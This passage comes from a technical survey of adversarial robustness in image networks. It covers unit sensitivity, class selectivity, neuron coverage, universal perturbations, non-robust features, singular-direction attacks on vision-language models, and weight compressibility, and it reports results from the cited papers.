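Other researchers measure how strongly a unit responds when the input changes. *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) uses the average absolute difference between a unit's output on the original picture and its output on the attacked one. To compare layers, the paper divides this difference by the size of the original output. In the last convolutional layer of a standard VGG-16 network, PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 changed the outputs by 188% on average, compared with 66% in an adversarially trained one. These averages are over either the most sensitive units or the whole layer.

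A unit can respond strongly without causing the error, because it may have little influence on the scores. In the layer before the scores, the rank correlation between a unit's response and its contribution to the wrong class averaged only 0.43 on CIFAR-10. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accounted for influence in *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* by multiplying each output by its weight before comparing original and attacked pictures.

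Zhang and colleagues also tested their sensitive units directly, by scaling down the outputs of the top 10%. When they multiplied these outputs by about 0.7, the network could no longer classify ordinary pictures, while doing the same to other units had little effect. At 0.95, clean accuracy was about the same whichever units were scaled, but scaling the sensitive units made the network slightly more resistant to attacks. The sensitive units therefore contribute to vulnerability, but, as in the pruning experiment, the network also depends on them to classify ordinary pictures.

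Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, used random noise instead of attacks. Their score, the neuron coverage change rate, measures how much the outputs of a network's units change when small Gaussian noise is added to the picture. Standard networks scored clearly higher than adversarially trained ones on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Counting errors under the same noise would have been misleading on CIFAR-10, where the standard network classified 93.5% of noisy pictures correctly and the two robust networks about 87%.

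The test covered only three networks per dataset, though. The two adversarially trained networks had nearly the same accuracy under PGD (47.2% and 47.3% on CIFAR-10), so the experiment shows only that the score can separate standard training from adversarial training. Pu and colleagues also used the score to detect adversarial examples. Because clean and attacked pictures had overlapping scores, they trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of picture apart, which required attacks to generate the training examples.

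Coppola and Lee (2024) came closer to isolating a cause in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied channels, each of which is the set of outputs a convolutional layer produces by applying one small filter, or kernel, across the picture. They ran the network on a picture and on its attacked version, replaced chosen channels in the clean run with the same channels from the attacked run, and then ran the rest of the network.

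In a CIFAR-10 network whose first layer has 16 channels, replacing one channel lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Replacing three particular channels lowered it by 98%, while most other sets of three had little effect. In a larger network trained on ten ImageNet classes, replacing four of the 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than half. These figures are for a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. With the Carlini–Wagner attack and an attack that uses only the network's outputs, the researchers had to replace almost all the channels to get such large drops, although the same combinations of channels still affected the scores most.

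Because the other channels kept their clean values, this test supports a causal claim that measuring responses cannot. Disturbing the three channels was enough to break the network for that version of PGD. Showing that the attack also needs those channels would require the opposite test, restoring them to their clean values while leaving the other 13 disturbed. There may also be no real picture that produces such a mixture of clean and attacked channels. The same caution applies to Δ, which also describes a change made inside the network.

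Coppola and Lee found that the most vulnerable channels tended to have kernels with large weights, and suggested that these kernels amplify the attack. Large weights cannot be the whole explanation, because multiplying a kernel's weights by 10 and compensating in the next layer changes neither the predictions nor the effect of replacing the channel.

The table compares the measures. Its last column gives the effect of multiplying a unit's output by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10.

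| Measure | Needs an attack | Changes the unit directly | Effect of rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ (Suri and Evans) | No | Yes | Unit looks 10 times less sensitive |
| Response to an attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No | Unit looks 10 times more sensitive |
| Response relative to original output (Zhang and colleagues) | Yes | No | None |
| Response times weight (Li and colleagues) | Yes | No | None |
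| Response to noise (Pu and colleagues) | No | No | Network looks less robust, unless the user corrects for scale |
| Channel replacement (Coppola and Lee) | Yes | Yes | None |

### Class selectivity

Another property of a unit is how strongly it favours one class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, measured this with the index

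(μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average output for its favourite class and μ_rest its average output for all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has an index of 0.8. Rescaling the unit doesn't change the index, and computing it requires no attack.

Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that raised or lowered the average selectivity index of the hidden layers, instead of removing units from a finished network. They trained 20 copies of most networks at each setting. Lowering selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary image corruptions. On a small version of ImageNet, average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%. But lowering selectivity made the networks more vulnerable to PGD and the fast gradient sign method, while raising it made them less vulnerable.

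The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training with PGD raised selectivity, and stronger training attacks raised it more. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation across finished networks. However, the extra loss term also changed other properties of the networks. For example, highly selective networks had smaller Jacobians, which could explain their robustness without any special role for selectivity.

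The attacks may also have been weak. Leavitt and Morcos allowed ℓ∞ changes of up to 16/255, but their PGD moved each pixel by only 0.0001 per step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the attack needs more than 600 steps to reach that limit, and 100 steps can change a pixel by less than a sixth of it. They checked for gradient masking and concluded that it did not fully explain the result, but it may explain part of it.

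The finding fits poorly with the idea behind low-sensitivity training. Suri and Evans argued that no single feature should strongly influence the prediction and that a classifier should rely on many redundant ones. Leavitt and Morcos found that networks which spread class information over many units were more vulnerable to attack, and suggested that units which respond consistently to many inputs give the attacker a larger target. The two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because they altered different layers and Leavitt and Morcos left the final scores alone. But in both, spreading information more widely did not give the best protection against a worst-case change.

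### Neuron coverage

Neuron coverage comes from software testing, where engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. For a neural network, it is the share of units that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. Later versions divide each unit's range of outputs into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. Researchers hoped that networks tested and retrained with high coverage would be more robust.

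The definition gives little reason to expect this. In the earlier network with two hidden units, the input (0.5, 0.5) activates both units, so one test gives 100% coverage at a threshold of zero without measuring the distance to the decision boundary. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) reports a similar problem in practice. Adversarial examples occurred throughout the regions that coverage criteria define, and high-coverage testing probably found errors because it searched for adversarial inputs, not because of its coverage.

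In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) ran the largest test of the idea, on 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and made the other 75 by retraining each one with adversarial examples from each of three attacks. They measured every network's coverage on the same test images and compared it with two measures of robustness, the CLEVER score and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

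Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz product. Taken at face value, the negative correlation means that networks with higher coverage were slightly less robust. Adding test inputs that raised coverage didn't predict a gain in robustness after retraining. But one version of coverage had a weak positive correlation with CLEVER on CIFAR-10.

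Neither measure is reliable, since CLEVER can overestimate the safe distance and the Lipschitz product can be extremely loose. This test could therefore have missed a real link between coverage and robustness. But *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), which judged networks by their performance under attack, reached a similar result. It retrained systems that locate people in pictures, with and without using coverage to guide the testing. Retraining improved robustness in both cases, and coverage added no significant gain. Coverage fell in most of the retrained networks but rose in some, so the direction of the change did not indicate robustness.

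## Input directions that affect many inputs

An attacker can affect a network's units only by changing the input, and some input changes have a similar effect on almost every picture. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that alters a network's prediction on a large share of inputs. Such directions are a natural target for attack-independent measures, because a weakness common to thousands of pictures must lie in the network or the data as a whole, and the network's derivatives may reveal it.

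### One change for many pictures

A perturbation v is universal for a size limit ξ and a tolerance δ if ‖v‖ ≤ ξ and adding v changes the predicted class of a random image with probability at least 1 − δ. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted class changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

Linear classifiers have universal perturbations because adding a vector v to any picture changes the score of class k by the same amount, w_k·v, where w_k is that class's weight vector. If v raises the score for "frog" by at least 20 more than any other score, every picture for which "frog" trails the top score by less than 20 is then classified as a frog. Deep networks aren't linear, so the discovery that they also have universal perturbations was a surprise.

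Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, ten per class. Their program goes through the pictures one at a time. If v doesn't change a picture's prediction, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that does. The program then adds that change to v and shrinks the result to fit the size limit. The table shows the fooling rates on 50,000 new pictures. The ℓ∞ limit was 10 brightness steps out of 255, and the ℓ2 limit was 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average picture.

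| Network | ℓ∞ limit of 10 | ℓ2 limit of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

The method fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of new pictures with only 500 training pictures, one for every two classes. Perturbations computed for one network fooled the others on 39% to 74% of pictures. Most of the altered predictions fell into a few classes, as in the linear example, although the method did not target any particular class.

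Training on the perturbations helped only a little. After the researchers retrained VGG-F on images altered by ten universal perturbations, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

### Boundaries that face the same way

For CaffeNet, random noise with an ℓ2 length of 2,000 changed the prediction for only 10% of pictures. Noise would need a length of about 20,000 to fool most pictures, and no fixed change could do much better if the decision boundaries near different pictures faced in unrelated directions. Noise has to be about √d times as long as the smallest successful change, where d is the number of input dimensions, so that smallest change typically has a length of about 50. A universal perturbation of length 2,000 is therefore about 40 times as long as a change tailored to one picture, but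 a tenth as long as the noise needed to fool most pictures.

To test whether the boundaries face similar directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to find the smallest change that alters each picture's classification. This change meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the boundary's normal at that point. They scaled each normal to length 1, stacked the normals in a matrix and computed its singular values, whose squares add up to the number of normals. The singular values fall faster when the normals are concentrated in fewer directions. For example, three identical normals have singular values of √3, 0 and 0, while three perpendicular ones have 1, 1 and 1.

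The singular values of CaffeNet's normals fell much faster than those of random directions, so most of the normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the pictures. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors fooled the network on 38% of new pictures, nearly four times as many as ordinary noise did.

That is still far below 85%. The original algorithm has the advantage of choosing its direction rather than drawing it at random. A random vector also points the wrong way for about half of the pictures, because if v crosses a flat boundary, −v moves away from it.

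### Boundaries that curve towards the pictures

Curvature can remove the sign problem. Suppose a boundary lies 1 unit above a picture and bends down towards it on both sides, so that its height at a sideways distance s is 1 − ½κs², where κ is the curvature. A sideways step of length √(2/κ) then reaches the boundary, whether it goes left or right. This length is 1 for κ = 2 and 10 for κ = 0.02. If the boundary were flat, no sideways step would reach it.

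Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) analyzed both cases in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*. For flat boundaries whose normals lie in an m-dimensional subspace, they proved that some vector v of length about √m times the distance to the boundary changes most predictions, if either v or −v can be used for each picture. The constants in the theorem are large. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9, and fooling 90% of pictures requires up to 49 times the distance to the boundary, only slightly less than the 55 times required with random noise on CIFAR-10. In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, so they concluded that flat boundaries could not fully explain the vulnerability.

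For curved boundaries, they proved that a random vector from a single subspace is a universal perturbation if the boundaries near most pictures bend towards those pictures along most directions of the same subspace. The greater the curvature, the shorter the vector can be.

They looked for such a subspace in LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They used DeepFool to move each of 100 training pictures to the boundary. At each boundary point they computed the Hessian of the difference between the two classes' scores, keeping only directions that run along the boundary, and averaged the 100 matrices. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which the boundary bends most towards the pictures on average. Random vectors from the span of these eigenvectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of new pictures, although the vectors were only a fifth as long as the noise needed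 to fool most pictures. The original algorithm achieved a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 pictures. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did worse.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) found that decision boundaries near natural images are flat in most directions, and that different images share the few strongly curved ones. Retraining on ten universal perturbations had so little effect because the subspace of curved directions contains many other such perturbations, nearly at right angles to those ten.

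Both methods depend on the DeepFool attack. It supplies the normals for the first and the boundary points for the second, so a different attack could give a somewhat different subspace.

### Singular vectors of hidden layers

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, found universal perturbations without DeepFool, labels or decision boundaries. They looked for the input change that most disturbs one hidden layer, on the assumption that a large disturbance there will carry through to the prediction. The method computes the Jacobian of that layer's outputs for each picture in a batch, stacks these matrices into one tall matrix J and finds the input change ε that maximises

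‖Jε‖_q subject to ‖ε‖_p = L.

The solution is called a (p, q)-singular vector. It is the ordinary first singular vector when p = q = 2. The researchers used p = ∞, to match an ℓ∞ limit, and q = 10.

Storing the matrix for 64 pictures and an early layer of VGG-19 would take about 30 terabytes. The program avoids storing it by using a version of power iteration. With p = ∞, each round ends by setting every pixel's change to +L or −L, keeping its sign. For a batch of one picture, with the loss in place of the hidden layer, this gives the fast gradient sign method.

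With the same limit of 10 brightness steps, the best perturbations computed from 64 pictures fooled VGG-19 on 60% of the 50,000 test pictures, VGG-16 on 52% and ResNet-50 on 44%. For VGG-19, perturbations computed from 16 pictures reached 56%. The earlier algorithm reached about 20% with 128 pictures in the researchers' own comparison, though it reaches 77.8% with 10,000. The singular vectors are therefore a way to find a shared weakness from few pictures, but not the best way to measure its severity.

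Khrulkov and Oseledets suggested that the singular value could measure robustness, but their results support this only weakly. In VGG-19, the layer with the 60% fooling rate had a singular value of 785, while another layer had a value of 1,275 and a rate of 33%. VGG-16 had larger values than VGG-19 in all four layers they list, but its highest fooling rate was lower. ResNet-50 did fit the suggestion, with much smaller values and the lowest maximum fooling rate of the three networks.

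Like neuron sensitivity, the singular value depends on the layer's scale, which has no effect on the predictions. The singular vector doesn't depend on the scale, so the method is better suited to finding sensitive directions than to comparing networks. A direction it finds may still be harmless if later layers don't pass on the disturbance.

### The directions a network classifies with

These methods find sensitive directions but don't explain why a network has them. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argued that a network is sensitive to these directions because it uses them to recognise its classes.

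They adapted the curvature method to look at one target class at a time:

1. Take every picture that the network does not assign to the target class, such as "frog".
2. Use DeepFool to move it to the boundary between its predicted class and "frog".
3. Compute the Hessian of the "frog" score minus the other class's score at that point.
4. Average the Hessians over all the pictures and find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

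A positive eigenvalue means the difference in scores curves upwards, so a large enough step either way should favour "frog". A negative eigenvalue means a step either way should count against "frog". Directions with eigenvalues near zero should have little effect.

A ReLU network has zero curvature at almost every input, so the calculation compares gradients at inputs a short distance apart. Jetley and colleagues point out that this in effect measures a smoothed version of the boundary.

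They then added each direction to test pictures in varying amounts and plotted the class scores. In a CIFAR-10 network, adding or subtracting the most positively curved direction for "frog" made the network classify pictures of all kinds as frogs. For example, it classified a deer with a faint pattern of diamond stripes as a frog. A negatively curved direction made it classify frogs as other classes. Flat directions had almost no effect on the scores over a wide range of amounts.

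The score curves had nearly the same shape for every picture and differed mainly in height. Each class score is therefore roughly the sum of two parts, one that depends only on the amount s of the chosen direction and one that depends on the rest of the picture. Suppose the first part adds s²/2 to the "frog" score and leaves the other scores alone. If the "frog" score for a picture of a deer is 8 below the top score, the label changes to "frog" at s = 4 or −4. If the gap is 18 for a picture of a truck, the label changes at s = 6 or −6. This explains both why one direction changes the labels of so many pictures and why universal perturbations move pictures into a few dominant classes.

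The symmetry may arise because objects with the same label can have opposite contrasts with their background, as a black bird and a white bird do against a blue sky. Ignoring the sign of the contrast therefore helps a network classify them. Jetley and colleagues note that MNIST networks may lack this symmetry, since every digit has the same contrast.

The next experiment tested whether the network needs these directions to classify ordinary pictures. For each class, the researchers kept a limited number of directions, projected every picture onto their span and measured the network's accuracy on the projected pictures. A relatively small number of the most curved directions was often enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy, and the sign of the curvature made little difference. The same number of flat directions preserved far less of it. Accuracy along the most curved directions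 was almost the same for training and test pictures, so the network's reliance on these directions is not overfitting in the usual sense.

Perturbations from DeepFool, the fast gradient sign method and the universal algorithm lay largely in the same subspaces. When Jetley and colleagues restricted DeepFool to subspaces useful for classification, it needed only small perturbations, but it needed much larger ones in other subspaces. They also found they could replace the Hessians with the singular vectors of stacked DeepFool perturbations, which made the analysis feasible for ImageNet networks.

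The directions that networks use to classify images clearly overlap with those along which they are vulnerable, but some of this overlap may come from the images themselves. Natural images vary far more in some directions than in others, and any subspace that contains most of an image will preserve most of the accuracy. In the MNIST and CIFAR tests, the subspaces in which DeepFool succeeded with small changes also kept more of the image. The experiment shows that networks are vulnerable along directions they use, but not that every useful direction must be vulnerable.

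### The downsampling test

If networks are vulnerable along the directions they use to classify, a defence that removes some of those directions should reduce the network's accuracy and leave it vulnerable along the rest. Jetley and colleagues tested this with a common defence that removes fine detail from each picture by shrinking and re-enlarging it before it enters the network. They computed DeepFool perturbations for undefended AlexNet on 2,000 ImageNet pictures 227 pixels wide, then applied them to the defended network at several strengths. The table shows the results.

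| Reduced width | Accuracy | Fooling rate, original size | Twice the size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no defence) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

At 200 pixels, the resizing defence lowered accuracy by two points and cut the fooling rate from 100% to 32.75%. It is weaker than it seems, because DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, leaving its perturbations barely large enough to fool the network. Resizing removed about 17% of their average length, enough to make most of them fail. Doubling the perturbations raised the fooling rate to 77.25%, and multiplying them by ten raised it to 97.65%. Even then, their average length was only about 2% of the picture's.

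The test shows that the low fooling rate came largely from a weak attack. The defended network may still have been less vulnerable than before, because the attack needed longer perturbations. Attacking the defended network directly would be a fairer comparison. Jetley and colleagues did this for widths of 100 and 120 pixels by restricting DeepFool to the directions that survive resizing, and reported that the attack was as effective as before.

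### Useful but non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reached a similar conclusion from the data instead of the network. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ,

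where E is the average over the data and ρ is positive. It is γ-robustly useful if it remains useful after the worst change δ that the threat model allows:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ.

A useful but non-robust feature satisfies the first condition for some clearly positive ρ but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0.

For example, suppose an input has two values. The first is 5 or −5, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time. The second is 0.1 or −0.1, and its sign always matches the label. After scaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.8 and the second 1. An attacker who can change each value by 0.2 lowers these to 0.76 and −1. A classifier that uses the first value is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. One that uses the second is right 100% of the time without the attack and never under it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it favours the second value.

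To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues created a training set whose labels all look wrong. They chose a new class for each CIFAR-10 training picture, used PGD to change the picture slightly until an ordinary network predicted that class, and then used the class as the picture's label. A picture might still look like a dog but carry the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

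With random target classes, the new network was right on 63.3% of the test pictures, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a second version, every picture of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would be wrong on nearly every test picture. The network trained on this version was still right on 43.7%. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for recognising real pictures, and the network must have learned it even though the visible objects belonged to other classes.

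This result also explains why adversarial examples transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that exploits those features can fool many of them. Architectures that learned more from the relabelled pictures were easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

In both accounts, attacks exploit information that helps with ordinary classification. Ilyas and colleagues describe the patterns that Jetley and colleagues found as examples of non-robust features. But Ilyas and colleagues count any function of the input as a feature, while Jetley and colleagues studied fixed directions. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to the data, which contain fragile signals that ordinary training does not discourage networks from using, whereas Jetley and colleagues attribute it to the network's simplistic response to its features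 and don't separate robust features from fragile ones. If robust features exist, training could in principle keep them and discard the rest.

### Adversarial examples that use no shared feature

Neither account covers every adversarial example. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish examples that exploit features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit the quirks of one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and measured how much the attack changed the networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference between real pictures of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means the attack altered features all the networks use, and a score near 0 indicates a bug.

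On CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of photographed house numbers), many of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while larger ones mostly exploited features. Bugs were also easier to undo by altering the picture. After the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured pictures attacked with ordinary PGD, 95.1% were still classified as the attacker's chosen class. Among pictures attacked with a method designed not to transfer, 3.9% stayed in that class and 85.7% returned to the correct one.

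The method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn the same features. This assumption may not hold for some designs and datasets. If it does, the minimum distortion of an ordinary network may often be the distance to a bug, and a universal perturbation gives more information about what the network has learned from the data.

This could also explain a result that seems to contradict the evidence on transfer. *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) used image networks to predict activity in the human visual system and found the small image changes that most altered each prediction. Changes computed from standard networks often had little effect on other networks, while those from adversarially trained networks transferred better and altered the images in meaningful ways. The changes were very small and computed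 in a single step, which makes them more likely than large universal perturbations to reflect the quirks of one network.

### Whether suppressing the directions must cost accuracy

Jetley and colleagues concluded that any gain in robustness from suppressing the network's response to these directions must reduce accuracy. Adversarially trained networks provide a test of this conclusion, because their training penalises this kind of response. The table shows the results of Ilyas and colleagues for CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ2 attacks of two sizes. To make the "robust" pictures in the third row, they started from unrelated pictures and altered them until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the originals.

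| Training | No attack | ℓ2 up to 0.25 | ℓ2 up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, on "robust" pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |

As predicted, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean inputs, but the loss was 4.4 points, compared with a gain of 70.9 points under the stronger attack. The loss is larger for more demanding threat models, such as the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

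The other half of the prediction, that a network stays just as vulnerable along its remaining directions, fails for adversarial training, which changes how the network responds to those directions. Jetley and colleagues derived the prediction for a trained network whose responses to the remaining directions do not change, as with downsampling. Pruning sensitive units fits that description too, and it also reduced accuracy without improving robustness.

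Robustness does not always require lower accuracy. In the example with two values, it lowers accuracy by ten percentage points only because the robust value is wrong 10% of the time. If that value were always right, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and robust, but ordinary training might still produce one that relies on the fragile value. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar case with simple artificial data, where standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier and adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It is an open question whether real pictures contain enough robust information for this.

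The third row of the table supports the view that the data matter, because standard training on altered pictures produced some robustness, though much less than adversarial training did. The gap is much larger under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, for which Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 61.6% with adversarial training and 2.0% with standard training on the altered pictures. They found that the "robust" pictures still contained non-robust features, and that adversarial training also protects against bugs, which changing the features would not remove.

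Universal perturbations seem to be easier to suppress than adversarial examples in general. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) noticed in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* that these perturbations concentrate the activity of a network's deeper layers in a few units. They measured this by converting a layer's outputs into probabilities and computing the entropy, which is low when a few units dominate. Their defence alters clean pictures to lower this entropy and retrains the network to classify the altered pictures correctly, using no more than 5% of the original training data.

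Across seven networks, the average success rate of universal perturbations aimed at a chosen class fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about two points. This is much better than retraining on the perturbations achieved, and it suggests that accuracy depends only slightly on the strong responses that universal perturbations exploit. These success rates don't cover attacks tailored to single images, which can use many other directions.

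### Directions that a layer almost erases

All of these methods look for the directions to which a network responds most. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that answer questions about pictures (Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5) and found that the directions to which a network responds least can matter too. Many linear layers in these models almost erase any signal along the bottom singular vectors of their weight matrices, whose singular values are near zero.

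An attack can do damage by moving information into a direction that the next layer shrinks. Suppose a layer multiplies signals along one direction by 10 and signals along another by 0.001. A signal of length 1 along the first direction produces an output of length 10. If an attack turns the signal to point along the second direction, the output has length 0.001, and whatever the signal represented is practically lost.

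The researchers first examined an existing attack that only makes the model's internal signals differ from those for the clean picture. In some layers, the attack also moved these signals towards the bottom ten singular vectors, while their alignment with the top ten stayed the same or fell. Attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input, did not show this pattern. The researchers then designed an attack that targets the bottom directions. On Qwen2.5-VL, it changed the model's descriptions much more than the same attack aimed at the top directions, which had only a minor effect.

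The new attack did better than six others on all three models. On a standard measure of similarity in meaning, it reduced scores by a further 8% to 20% relative to the best rival on Qwen2.5-VL, by up to 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and by at most 0.8% on Gemma 3. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues attribute these differences to the number of layers with singular values near zero, and state that Qwen2.5-VL has the highest proportion. But in their figures the proportion is highest for LLaVA-1.5, where 27.7% of layers have a singular value below 0.001, compared with 24.9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.2% for Gemma 3. Three models are also too few to establish the link, and the researchers chose which layers to target by testing where the attack worked best.

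The finding complicates the focus on top directions but doesn't overturn it, because the bottom singular vectors describe signals inside the model, while universal perturbations are changes to the input image. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 0.005, so the earlier layers must have amplified those changes greatly to change the direction of the internal signals so much. A measure based only on each layer's largest singular value would capture that amplification but miss the later loss of information.

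## Compression and superposition as causes of sensitive directions

If one small change can fool a network on thousands of pictures, the network's layers must respond unusually strongly to changes in a few directions. Training could produce such directions in two ways, according to recent explanations. In the first, a layer concentrates its weights in a few rows or singular directions and so amplifies changes along them. In the second, superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature disturbs others.

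### Concentrating a layer's weights

*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies layers that are easy to compress. Each row of a layer's weight matrix holds the weights of one unit. If a few rows dominate, engineers can delete the other units with little effect on accuracy. They can also replace the matrix with a low-rank one if a few singular values dominate.

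The drawback is that the layer amplifies changes along the dominant directions more. The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, measures the total size of a layer's weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Suppose a layer with 100 inputs and 100 units has a Frobenius norm of 10. If its 100 singular values are equal, each is 1 and the layer doesn't amplify any change to its input. If only four are nonzero and those four are equal, each is 5, and a change along any of those four directions becomes five times as long.

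For a layer of width h, let k be the number of dominant singular values and s the share of the sum of all singular values that lies outside those k. Let β measure how unequal the dominant ones are, so that the k-th largest is (1 − β) times the largest. Barsbey and colleagues proved that

‖W‖₂ ≤ [(1 − s)/(1 − β)] · (√h/k) · ‖W‖_F.

A layer can stretch a change in its input by at most the total size of its weights times a factor that grows as fewer singular values account for more of the sum.

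A rising upper bound doesn't prove that the norm itself rises. In the example with four equal singular values, the bound is 25, although a layer with a Frobenius norm of 10 can never stretch anything by more than 10. A lower bound in the paper's appendix is better evidence:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − hs²)/k) · ‖W‖_F.

This gives exactly 5 in the example, but it is informative only when s is below 1/√h, or 10% for this layer. It is therefore useful only for strongly compressible layers.

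For ℓ∞ attacks, a similar upper bound uses the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. If all 10,000 weights in the example layer are 0.1, every row sums to 10. If only four rows have nonzero weights, all equal to 0.5, each of those rows sums to 50. If each of the four rows instead has a single nonzero weight of 5, each sums to 5. The Frobenius norm is 10 in all three cases. Concentrating weight in a few rows therefore raises the largest row sum, while concentrating it within rows lowers it. In the experiments, a penalty on individual weights offset the harm from dominant rows, but not from dominant singular values.

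As with rescaled scores, a large norm helps the attacker only if the layer amplifies the perturbation more than it amplifies the differences between classes.

### From one layer to a trained network

To bound a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' bounds together and then correct for alignment. The correction makes the product smaller when the directions that one layer amplifies are not the ones that the next layer amplifies. Let L̂ be the result and C the weights of the final layer. For a two-class network with the logistic loss and ℓ2 changes of up to ε,

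average loss under attack ≤ average ordinary loss + ε · L̂ · ‖C‖₂.

The researchers checked this on networks with two hidden layers of 300 units, trained to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They varied the rank of the hidden layers and measured the robustness gap, which is the loss under attack minus the ordinary loss. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the gap but was about ten times too large. It therefore ranked these networks well but did not predict how vulnerable each one was. The test covered only one small network design on an easy task, and both the bound and the gap also depend on the scale of the network's scores.

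To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers ran another experiment in which they trained MNIST networks with one hidden layer of 400 units and penalised the sum of the layer's singular values, while holding its Frobenius norm fixed. As the penalty increased, accuracy under attack fell sharply. The perturbations aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and caused larger changes in the hidden layer's outputs, relative to its outputs for the original picture. On CIFAR-10, 100 attacks on an ordinary network together used all of the top 20 singular directions, while attacks on a compressible network concentrated on a few.

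The same pattern appeared in larger networks. When the researchers fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, to read house numbers, the strongest penalty on rows lowered its clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 2/255 fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. ResNet18 showed the same effect under AutoAttack, so a weak attack probably doesn't explain the result. The effect also persisted under adversarial training and when the researchers reused a compressible network's internal layers for a new dataset.

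These experiments used a limit of 2/255 instead of the usual 8/255 because ordinary networks almost always fail at 8/255. One uncompressed vision transformer classified 11.1% of pictures correctly at 2/255 and none at 8/255. Compressibility can therefore make a fragile network more fragile, but it doesn't explain why uncompressed networks are so fragile.

Penalties that encourage compression do not always reduce robustness. The standard penalty on rows also shrinks the weights overall. A light penalty slightly improved ResNet18's robustness, and the harm from concentration outweighed the benefit only at higher strengths.

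### Universal perturbations as a test

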